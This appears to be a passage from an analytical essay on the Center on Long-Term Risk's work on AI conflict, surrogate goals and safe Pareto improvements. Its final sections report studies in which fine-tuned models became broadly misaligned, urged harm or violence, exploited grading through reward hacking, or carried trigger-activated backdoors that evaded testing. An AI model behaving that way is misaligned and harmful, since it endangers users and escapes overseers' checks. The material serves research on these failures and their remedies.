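Even when the two communities feared the same outcomes, they could disagree about whether preventing extinction was good. Suppose that one in 20 futures in which humanity avoids extinction is hellish. Project A is then worth 0.01 × (95 − 5) = 0.9 to Carla, but about −0.04 to Ben, so he would rather nobody carried it out. Groups that published arguments like Ben's could easily alarm people who had devoted their careers to preventing extinction.

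In 2019 the two sides tried to reduce this tension. That May, organisers titled a workshop for 21 safety and strategy researchers "Preventing disvalue from AI". On average, participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. They had all chosen to come, so they were probably more sympathetic than most researchers, but they included people from OpenAI and DeepMind, who spent two and a half days on the subject.

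The same year, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, worked on two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. Beckstead recommended that writers mention beliefs and priorities that matter to people concerned with s-risks. CLR asked writers on its own side to discuss pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, consider emphasising moral cooperation and uncertainty, concentrate on practical questions where possible, and anticipate misrepresentation. It felt responsible for making sure that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing also shared its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence.

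Beckstead worked hard to get others in the movement to read and endorse his guidelines, and CLR sent its own to the most active authors. CLR expected this to bring more help from outside experts, better representation of s-risks in popular writing, and more interest from large funders. It later admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, and that some people in its network were unhappy with the outcome. At the end of 2019 neither set of guidelines was public, because CLR was waiting to hear whether Beckstead's supporters wanted to publish his.

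Beckstead was also one of the two people who investigated Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, dates the award to July 2019. Open Philanthropy said it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt ambivalent about much of EAF's work. It thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could do more harm than good unless it was communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar groups to emphasise goals shared by people with different values. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as support for the effective altruism community, not for AI safety.

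The grant was large for its recipient. Spread over two years, it was worth about half of what CLR planned to spend in 2020. But it shows only that an extinction-focused funder was willing to pay for a more cooperative suffering-focused community. It is poor evidence that the funder thought research on threats was as valuable as research on alignment. The guidelines are also mixed evidence, because asking writers to mention certain concerns suggests that they were leaving them out.

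### Did outreach change the forecast?

The suffering-focused groups tried to interest others in their subject by inviting outsiders to workshops, visiting other research groups and choosing topics that would appeal to people with other priorities. They also helped to start the field of cooperative AI. By 2024 their ideas had reached Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been ambivalent about them. Lukas Finnveden, who worked there, included surrogate goals in a published series of project ideas.

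The original premise may still have been true even if these efforts persuaded some extinction-focused researchers, because it was about what those researchers would do on their own. Yudkowsky's work in 2017 is better evidence against the premise than any project that CLR inspired. But successful persuasion weakens the case for CLR doing the research itself. Persuading 3 per cent of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count to switch would more than double the number working on conflict, while CLR hoped to hire at most four researchers in 2026.

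The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has moved somewhat towards this strategy. It plans to ask contacts at AI companies for advice on its proposals about safe Pareto improvements, and to hire a coordinator who will focus on people connected to those companies. But CLR mentions agreement on the value of safe Pareto improvements only among people who have thought a lot about s-risks. Outside researchers have taken up its work on malicious personas, but that problem also matters to AI companies and to people worried about extinction.

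Outreach has therefore worked best where the two sides already wanted the same thing. It has done less for work like project B, which only makes a lost future less terrible. An extinction-focused researcher will do more of that work only after deciding that hellish futures are worse, more likely or easier to prevent than they had thought. The suffering-focused groups had cut back their public moral arguments about how bad such futures would be, and they published very little about how likely those futures were.

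## Was conflict work tractable?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview of its research, Clifton suggested that conflict work might be easier than alignment because preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else that people want from AI. Baumann had similarly argued in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that if human values are complicated, and an AI that misses a small part of them can ruin the rest, then avoiding a short list of outcomes is a less ambitious goal.

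### Is it easier to prevent only the worst outcomes?

Even if catastrophic conflict is unlikely, reducing the risk further may be difficult. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of avoiding such conflict if nobody works on preventing it. The remaining 5 per cent may consist mostly of cases that nobody can do much about, such as two rivals whose systems lock in incompatible demands within seconds. Tractability depends on how much of that 5 per cent a few researchers could remove.

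Clifton himself offered two counterarguments. The first was that the best way to prevent conflict may be to work on the larger problem that alignment and cooperative AI researchers study, even if conflict is only one part of it. Similarly, teaching an AI doctor medicine may be a better way to stop it from ever recommending a fatal dose than giving it a list of fatal doses. The second was that conflict between misaligned systems may be harder to prevent than misalignment itself.

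Baumann also raised a more general doubt, that the main difficulty might be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. If developers can't make a system reliably follow any rule, a simple rule against threats is no more useful than a complicated one. Baumann replied that many arguments against early safety work, such as that advanced AI may be far off or may use entirely different methods, apply equally to alignment. But this shows only that worst-case AI safety is no less tractable than alignment, and both could be hopeless.

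The doubt matters much less for conflict between aligned systems. By assumption, developers can get these systems to do what they ask, so the difficulty is knowing what to ask for. Partial prevention therefore looks most promising where alignment has already succeeded.

In 2023 Gloor pointed out that preventing s-risks requires forecasting one step further than alignment does. Alignment researchers have to foresee what the first transformative AI systems will be like, but people trying to prevent s-risks also have to foresee what those systems will do in a world they have already transformed. Gloor saw very little evidence that anyone can forecast that far ahead. He also thought the field's origins had made the work harder, because he and his colleagues had started with overwhelmingly bad outcomes and looked for ways they might come about, rather than choosing a subject for its tractability.

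He still thought the work could succeed, because an agent keeps pursuing its goals in very different circumstances. People who can shape the goals of the next powerful agents therefore don't have to predict every situation those agents will meet. Surrogate goals are a good example, since a system that has one keeps it in every later dispute.

### How a surrogate goal changes a threat

Suppose a rival demands 30 from the owner of an AI system and threatens to do 100 of damage otherwise. The system gives in 80 per cent of the time. When it refuses, the rival carries out the threat half the time, so the damage occurs 10 per cent of the time overall. On average the owner loses 0.8 × 30 = 24 by giving in and 0.1 × 100 = 10 through the damage, a total of 34.

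Now suppose that, before any dispute begins, the owner makes the system care as much about preventing anyone from pressing a harmless button as about preventing the damage. The rival can then threaten to press the button and expect the same response. The system still gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the rival still carries out half of the threats the system refuses, so a 10 per cent chance of 100 in damage becomes a 10 per cent chance that the rival presses the button. On average, the owner's loss falls from 34 to 24, and the rival still collects 24.

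As with Alice's platinum sphere, the extortion continues and only the harm from carried-out threats disappears. The change also leaves the rival no worse off, whereas an owner's commitment to refuse every threat would hurt the rival and give it a reason to resist or to commit first.

The change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) because neither side would lose by switching to the button, whatever the percentages are. This would still be true if the system gave in 20 per cent of the time instead of 80. The two sides therefore don't need to agree on what is fair or who would have won, and disagreements about these questions often cause bargaining to fail.

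Some SPIs involve no new goals. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda for CLR, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause that takes effect only if the other has added one too. The clause says that if the talks fail, both will try to take over without using doomsday devices, so they would still fight, but much less destructively.

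### Would both sides accept the substitute?

A threat to press a button is easy to make and believe because pressing it costs nothing. In practice, the substitute threat would have to cost the threatener about as much to carry out as the original. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) used burning money as the substitute. A rival that would have spent $100 on advertisements attacking a business can threaten to burn $100 instead.

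The rival must also prefer the substitute. If the system cares equally about both threats, the rival has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the system less willing to give in to real threats. But then a rival that ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, may do real damage more often. DiGiovanni's solution is to make carrying out the substitute slightly less bad for the rival. If carrying out the damage would lower the rival's payoff by 20 and the substitute would lower it by 19, the rival gains 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average by switching, which is a small but sufficient reason.

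The rival also has to believe that the system really cares about the substitute, and it has good reason to doubt this. Before the change, refusing exposed the owner to an average loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so paying 30 was better. Afterwards, refusing exposes the owner to no loss, so the owner would like the system to refuse every time. A rival that expects this will go back to threatening real damage. This is why Clifton wrote in 2021 that the SPI framework relied on agents being transparent to each other.

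Later work has tried to relax this condition. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on promises that the other side can check afterwards by observing what the players did. This requires much less than letting a rival inspect a system's workings, but it works only if breaking a promise is penalised, and after a decisive war it may not be. Other SPIs require more than ordinary transparency. In the setting of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), each agent must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments.

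Even agents that want an SPI may want different ones, which recreates the bargaining problem the SPI was supposed to solve. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would each choose to take part and settle on the same SPI. That SPI guarantees each agent at least what it would get by conceding everything the other side demanded. This guarantee is weak in an ordinary negotiation but valuable when the alternative is mutual destruction. The conditions include assumptions about what each agent expects of a rival that refuses to take part, and DiGiovanni still lists these assumptions among the questions that need more research.

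Vojta Kovařík worked on objections to surrogate goals during a trial period at CLR and published them in 2021. He called his main objection "unrealistic framing". DiGiovanni links it to Oesterheld's worry that people who know years in advance that their AI will have a surrogate goal may make many other decisions differently, such as how to train the AI. The button calculation assumed that everything else stayed the same. A company that expects to lose nothing from carried-out threats might train its system to bargain harder, or get into disputes it would otherwise have avoided.

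DiGiovanni's agenda describes two tests that a suspicious counterpart might apply to an agent. An agent passes the first, participation independence, if it demands the same share of a resource, say 60 per cent, whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. It still fails the stricter test, foreknowledge independence, if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the counterpart would not join. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter test is necessary. If it is, developers may have to adopt surrogate goals before deciding anything else about how their systems will bargain, which is hard to arrange because few developers know about the idea.

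### A game of Chicken with a smaller crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken in which each driver can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second driver 0. Nobody would expect the second driver to concede, since swerving is always better for them.

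Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they do and pay each other will depend on what both wrote. The payoffs change as follows.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
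| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Since all the payoffs change in the same way, each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, so a driver who expected to win the original game should expect to win this one. But no outcome is worse for anyone, and a clash does much less harm.

Part of the extra value comes from the choice that nobody would normally make. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives them 3 of the resulting 8. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12, for an average payoff of 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 each.

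Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own winnings or sell an outside party a contract that depends on the result. With outside parties, SPIs exist in nearly every game that isn't a pure fight over a fixed total. In randomly generated games, their methods produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. The theory has made steady progress, but all of it assumes that players can make joint binding commitments and will treat the pieces of paper as seriously as the real choice. Two great powers might not manage this because, unlike companies that can go to court, they might have nobody to enforce their contract.

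### Agents trained apart

Before relying on SPIs to soften failed bargains, developers might try to build agents whose bargains fail less often. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested small learning agents in four games in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), whose results Clifton had cited.

Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the coin game, each player has a colour. A player scores 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

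In the other two games, more than one outcome can be considered fair. In the researchers' version of Bach or Stravinsky, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, the higher total, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each, the more equal split. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This is best by a third standard, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two gains (4.5, compared with 4 for either concert).

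The fourth game is played on the coin grid and involves the same disagreement. The players can collect some coins only by acting together. Concentrating on these coins gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. The other player can sometimes take a coin alone to make the payoffs more equal.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. In LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In the second method, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishes a partner that seems to be cheating. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs, as if two companies had built them independently. A pair scored 1 if it did as well as possible by at least one of the fairness standards, and 0 if cooperation failed completely.

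Agents from separate runs usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the simpler coin game. In the other two games, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the harder coin game, two tit-for-tat agents that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82. When one of them played with a partner that also cared about equality, the score fell to 0.12. The first agent treated some of its partner's attempts to be fair as cheating and punished them. With the players' positions swapped, the score was 0.92, probably because the player who cared about equality now had the advantage and no reason to object.

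Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept either standard and can switch when a partner seems to be following the other. Replacing the equality-minded partner with one of these flexible agents raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. But if its partner never switches, a flexible agent follows the partner's standard. Each developer therefore has a reason to build an agent that never switches and hope the other builds a flexible one.

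These results are mixed evidence of tractability. A simple change to the agents prevented most of the failures, which suggests that technical work can help. The remaining problem is incentives, and no training method can solve it unless developers agree to use that method. The agents were also very unlike real negotiators. Each knew exactly what the other wanted, which made bargaining easier, but they couldn't talk, which made it harder.

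### Bargaining between language models

Language models do much better in conflicts when they can talk to each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models draw on a shared, limited stock of resources for their private projects. If the two together took more of any resource than was available, neither earned anything that round. Each pair played four rounds, and in some games each model could send up to five messages before every decision. In the games with the most conflict, pairs earned 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint reward when they could send messages and 18.0 per cent when they could not.

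The mixed pairs did better than Stastny's results would suggest. In the games with the most conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the best possible reward, compared with 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet. Yao and colleagues think differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict. So independently developed systems don't always bargain worse with each other than with copies of themselves.

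Still, the models took too much in about a quarter of the rounds with the most conflict. They usually recovered, and 83.3 per cent of the rounds after such a failure produced some reward. But CLR worries most about conflicts that have no next round. The game also gave neither model a way to threaten the other or to bind itself in advance, so it provides little evidence about commitment races.

In some other tests, models have been cooperative, even submissive. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* reports that language models in a 2025 trading experiment negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which players can lose points by claiming the same items. Two open-weight models from OpenAI behaved much like agents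 designed to be cooperative. The larger one did better, but more reasoning did not improve the results.

An agent that accepts most offers will rarely start a conflict, but it may serve its owner badly. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), 17 models bargained for users against institutions. The rate at which the models succeeded while staying faithful to their users fell by 7 percentage points when they faced very low opening offers, and by 9 when they faced stonewalling. Owners who get tired of losing may ask developers for tougher negotiators, which could create stubborn agents like the ones that failed in Stastny's experiment.

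Oesterheld and colleagues' work on surrogate goals is the most direct test of CLR's ideas. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the substitute version. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

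Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first decides whether the threat is a substitute, then rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a separate session. That session leaves out the fact that the original threat was harmless, so the model has no special reason to refuse. A rival would distrust an owner who was tempted to refuse substitute threats, and this method removes that temptation within the model.

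The researchers also tested whether the models had become averse to burning money in general. In 1,216 situations unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for training and more than 10 for simple instructions given to models that answered without reasoning first.

These experiments show that a developer can give a language model something close to a surrogate goal, with few side effects. They don't show that the goal would deflect a threat, because nobody tested whether a threatener would believe in it and threaten to burn money instead. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models tended never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real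 ones. Designers who want to preserve a model's normal response to threats first need to make sure that response is sensible.

### How CLR judged its own work

CLR's own assessments were cautious. In 2020 Clifton called surrogate goals a "little-discussed proposal". A year later he did not think researchers understood them well enough to say confidently how promising they were. He said the same of collaborative game specification, in which agents would agree on a shared mathematical model of their dispute, including how likely each thinks the other is to be bluffing. That might prevent a war that starts because one side mistakes a real threat for a bluff, but not one that starts because both have already committed to incompatible demands. Clifton and Maxime Riché had also developed an algorithm for agents that learn as they interact, but Clifton doubted it had much practical use. He thought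 its value was in showing what such agents would have to deal with, and in the practice it gave the two of them.

In *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described its best candidate interventions as either "indirect" or "non-robust", with the non-robust ones needing more study before use. The same review listed twelve research reports and better models of how conflicts might start, so CLR was making more progress on understanding the problem than on finding ways to address it.

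By June 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a new plan for its empirical work, which it called a measurement agenda. But CLR says on its *Research* page that the 2020 agenda influences its current priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

### Could the work backfire?

A developer can train its system to make smaller demands to avoid conflict, but rivals may then exploit it. If the developer trains it to stand firm instead, its demands are more likely to clash with a rival's. SPIs are attractive partly because they are meant to leave both sides' demands unchanged. This fails if agents respond to the existence of SPIs by demanding more, the difficulty Kovařík and Oesterheld raised.

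Ordinary safety rules can also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, which sounds like a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. But a misaligned system might abuse even a narrow exception, so the exception would need careful wording.

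The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has responded by studying when and how to intervene, which developments would show that the time had come, and how well-meant measures might make things worse, such as attempts to promote SPIs that end up undermining them. Its review of 2025 calls this work "strategic readiness". DiGiovanni's agenda applies the same caution to AI companies. CLR wants to show them narrow, unmistakable errors in how models reason about SPIs, and to avoid trying to change how models bargain in general. It is also building a test of how well AI systems can do research on SPIs, but plans to keep it private for now because companies might train on it and so speed up progress in general reasoning.

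Several of the people behind the conflict agenda have taken this uncertainty further. In the 2025 paper *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Clifton, DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Sylvester Kollin argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences often have no idea which option is best, because they can't assess the consequences in the distant future. They develop a way to set such consequences aside and conclude that it favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the long term. The argument isn't specific to conflict work, but if it is right, even an SPI that worked perfectly in theory might not justify spending money on the distant future.

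### Taking SPIs to AI companies

CLR had planned to turn its draft proposals for AI companies into practical requests in 2026. DiGiovanni's agenda, published that April, listed a clear explanation for the companies' technical staff as still to be written. It would show how current training practices could accidentally rule out SPIs and suggest low-effort ways to prevent this. For now, CLR is asking companies only to keep SPIs possible, for instance by including good material about them in their training data.

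The case for the work has also become more modest. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without anyone's help, since SPIs benefit every side. The remaining danger is that hasty commitments by AI systems or their owners will make SPIs impossible before anyone has thought about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic conflict that an SPI could make harmless, that systems would use one 90 per cent of the time anyway, and that CLR's work prevents a tenth of the failures. The chance of disaster then falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.45 per cent, a drop of 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. That would be a great achievement for a handful of people, but every number here is a guess, and the share of failures that CLR prevents is the hardest to defend.

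Requests that AI companies can easily grant suit a group of CLR's size. A company could add a few documents to its training data with little effort, while a change in how its models negotiate would need testing and might lose it customers. But the easier changes are also less certain to affect what a very advanced system does years later.

Ten years after Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals, none of the work that CLR lists for 2026 describes an AI company adopting them or any other SPI. One article from that year examines three reasons an agent might refuse to take part in an SPI. In CLR's published SPI plans for 2027, DiGiovanni intends to keep seeking expert advice and would not be surprised if the priorities changed again.

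## Comparative advantage: were these groups the right people for it?

The last premise in the argument for conflict work was that the suffering-focused groups had a comparative advantage in it. Comparative advantage depends on how much other work each group would have to give up to study conflict. A group can therefore have a comparative advantage in conflict work even if every other group does it better, as long as it is even further behind in the alternative.

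### Two groups and two kinds of work

Suppose that in one year a small suffering-focused group, S, can produce either 2 units of alignment work or 4 units of conflict work. A larger group of alignment researchers, X, can produce either 10 units of alignment work or 5 of conflict work. X is better at both. But for each unit of conflict work, S gives up half a unit of alignment work, while X gives up two, so S should study conflict.

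If each group splits its year evenly, S produces 1 unit of alignment work and 2 of conflict work, and X produces 5 and 2.5. Together they produce 6 units of alignment work and 4.5 of conflict work. If S spends the whole year on conflict instead, it produces 4 units, and X can produce the missing half unit in a tenth of its year and 9 units of alignment work in the rest. The total amount of conflict work stays the same, and the total amount of alignment work rises by 3 units.

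Now suppose S can produce only 1 unit of conflict work in a year and X can produce 10. S gives up two units of alignment work for each unit of conflict work, while X gives up only one. S should now do alignment work, even though X is five times as good at it.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the real groups, and it would be hard to define a unit of either kind of work. But by the same reasoning, a critic of the premise has to argue that alignment researchers' lead over CLR's staff would be greater in conflict work than in alignment, not just that they would be better at conflict work.

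### When the groups want different things

The example also assumes that both groups value both kinds of work. Suppose instead that S cares only about conflict work, because it can't tell whether alignment work reduces suffering on balance, and that X cares only about alignment. Each group will then work on its own subject regardless of comparative advantage. With the second set of figures, S produces 1 unit of conflict work and X produces 10 units of alignment work, although X could do conflict work ten times as well as S.

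Both would do better with a deal. S could spend its year on alignment and produce 2 units. In return, X could spend 15 per cent of its year on conflict, giving up 1.5 units of alignment work to produce 1.5 units of conflict work. X would then get 10 − 1.5 + 2 = 10.5 units of alignment work instead of 10, and S would get 1.5 units of conflict work instead of 1. But S's researchers would have to spend a year on work they don't believe in and trust strangers to do the conflict work.

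In 2023 Gloor suggested a less demanding approach, in which people who care about the long-term future would treat their projects as one portfolio reflecting the range of values in the community. They would take on the projects they are best placed to do, to some extent even when those projects mainly serve someone else's values. An alignment researcher with a good idea for reducing s-risks would then work on it without first adopting suffering-focused ethics.

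Gloor offered several reasons why such a researcher might agree. Many people are unsure what they would value after more reflection. Others accept that they should help people with different values when they can help a lot while giving up little themselves. He also compared people who hope for a vast and happy future to parents who want many children. Such parents have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that no child ends up predictably miserable.

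This appeal to goodwill asks little of each person, so it is more realistic than a formal exchange. But in practice, donors and researchers have mostly chosen projects according to their own priorities. If extinction-focused researchers won't study conflict, suffering-focused researchers have a reason to do it even when the extinction-focused researchers would be better at it. Much of the support that comparative advantage was supposed to provide therefore comes from the claim that extinction-focused researchers would neglect the worst outcomes.

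### Motivation and skills

The groups had some relevant skills. In 2021 Clifton complained that AI safety lacked people who understood interactions between several systems, which suggests that CLR had found a gap it could fill. Its 2020 agenda drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of what it is reasonable to believe. Few people training language models at the time would have had much reason to learn most of these fields.

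Decision theory was probably the group's strongest subject. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* page lists a 2021 article in *The Journal of Philosophy* that Oesterheld wrote with William MacAskill and three others. It also lists Oesterheld's 2017 work on why agents might cooperate with others whose decisions resemble their own, even if they never meet. Such work is useful preparation for thinking about AI systems that can predict or inspect one another. Each of the main papers since then on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in bargaining also has Oesterheld, Clifton or DiGiovanni among its authors. That may be because these researchers were unusually good at the subject, or because few other people thought it worth their time.

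But Clifton was comparing CLR with the rest of AI safety, and economists and computer scientists in universities knew more game theory than either. In the same overview, Clifton listed building the group's own expertise as one purpose of its work, so it did not yet have all the skills it needed. The money to set up a university laboratory for cooperative AI in 2021 went to Conitzer, an established academic, not to CLR. CLR's advantage may have been in noticing a neglected question, and other people could then do much of the research.

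The clearest advantage was motivation. People who put the prevention of suffering first would keep working on s-risks when the subject was obscure and poorly paid. Mia Taylor's departure from CLR shows how much this can matter. She became interim research director in early 2025 and left that August for Forethought, another research organisation. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good working on other priorities, largely because her ethical views differed from CLR's and were not suffering-focused.

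At CLR, Taylor was first author of a paper on how language models learn bad behaviour and helped write the group's new strategy. So she could do the work without sharing the group's values, but she didn't want to continue. At an organisation as small as CLR, keeping people may have been as important as finding the most skilled ones.

### Gloor's doubts about the early researchers

In 2023 Gloor questioned whether he and the other early s-risk researchers had been well suited to the work. They had taken up the subject because of their moral views, and there was no particular reason to expect the people most troubled by the worst outcomes to be the best at preventing them. Gloor thought it plausible that the group had little advantage apart from its motivation.

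He also thought that the most promising direct measures now required a good understanding of how AI systems are built and trained, which most s-risk researchers lacked. CLR had started working with language models, but he still saw a significant gap between its most experienced people and alignment researchers.

Gloor wanted to prevent the development of powerful AIs with "little to lose". An AI that cares only about paperclips would value an empty universe and a paradise for humans almost equally, since neither contains many paperclips. If humans seemed likely to win, it would have little to lose by starting a war that gave it even a 1 per cent chance of taking over. An AI that also put some value on human survival would have a reason to accept a settlement. Researchers can use bargaining theory to explain why the paperclip AI is dangerous, but to avoid building it they would need to understand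 how training produces goals.

Gloor addressed alignment researchers who like to think about how the future as a whole might go. He conceded that it might be too early to design safeguards, but thought these researchers would be the first to notice when that changed. He told them not to assume that s-risk specialists had everything covered, and invited them to contact him or Torges.

Gloor's argument shows that alignment researchers may be better than CLR at one important kind of s-risk work. It doesn't show that they have a comparative advantage in it, because an expert on how AI systems form goals is also valuable to alignment. Gloor accepted that the answer depends on what each person would otherwise be doing. His doubts also apply less to SPIs, where the hard questions are still largely about game theory.

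### The 2025 plan

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had reached a similar view about part of its own research. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, its researchers said they needed to know how the goals a system picks up early in training affect the goals it ends up with. They did not think CLR had a comparative advantage in answering this question, and expected alignment or other machine learning researchers to answer it.

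The group still wanted to do experiments. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the 2024 plan for CLR's empirical work, proposed identifying properties that would make AI systems more likely to end up in catastrophic conflict, designing ways to detect them, and testing current systems. The aim was still to prevent conflict, but the method was now much closer to that of safety researchers elsewhere.

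In February 2025, Taylor and Cook wrote in *2025 Plans* that many promising technical ways of reducing s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community, so CLR would concentrate on building expertise and relationships with these groups. They wanted CLR to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year. Most of its research would be work with language models that outsiders could understand and judge, which could also bring the outside evaluation that CLR had lacked in 2021.

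The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was considering three subjects. The first was how models acquire personas, or characters with stable traits. The second was how models behave in long interactions and negotiations with one another, which was closest to the 2020 agenda. The third was how to get AI assistants to help with strategy and other conceptual research, which CLR expected companies to neglect. It planned to choose based on how tractable each subject was, how well it suited the team, and how many opportunities it offered to work with outsiders.

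CLR chose to work on personas, and comparative advantage seems to have guided the decision. Two of its three criteria concerned CLR and its possible partners, and only tractability concerned the problem itself. The group had already contributed to a result about how models acquire malicious personas.

### Emergent misalignment

In the experiment behind this result, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke of CLR and colleagues took finished language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the examples, users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them code with security flaws, without warning them. The researchers then asked the models about other things.

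According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. Several leading models showed the effect, and the published abstract reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

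When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, even though the assistant still wrote insecure code. So the flaws alone did not cause the problem. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. The resulting model became malicious only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know about it could easily have missed the danger.

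One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that traits which go together in the text also go together in the model. A character who secretly sabotages a customer's software probably has other unpleasant traits, so training a model to behave like this may bring out those traits too. Nobody has established this as the full explanation, and according to Nature Asia's press release, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

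Later work by CLR's researchers and their collaborators showed that training examples that look much less sinister can also make models misaligned. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit flaws in the grading. GPT-4.1 then produced fantasies about becoming a dictator and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another study that CLR lists, the same model gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on examples of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture.

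These experiments show that training can produce a cruel character by accident. But a chatbot that recommends poison is very different from a powerful agent that tortures people to win a negotiation, and the same model sometimes gave good answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke et al.) acknowledged that it was betting on the first very powerful systems resembling today's. Heavy training to win rewards might instead produce minds that no human character describes, or traits that always emerge because they are useful.

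### Inoculation prompting

CLR then led work on a remedy, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). Six of the paper's seven authors listed CLR as an affiliation. The team added an instruction to each training example that explicitly told the model to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction after training and checked whether the model still had the trait.

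In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with an instruction to always speak in Spanish, the trained model replied in English but still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

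The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced its later misbehaviour, whether the examples contained insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes. The model still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

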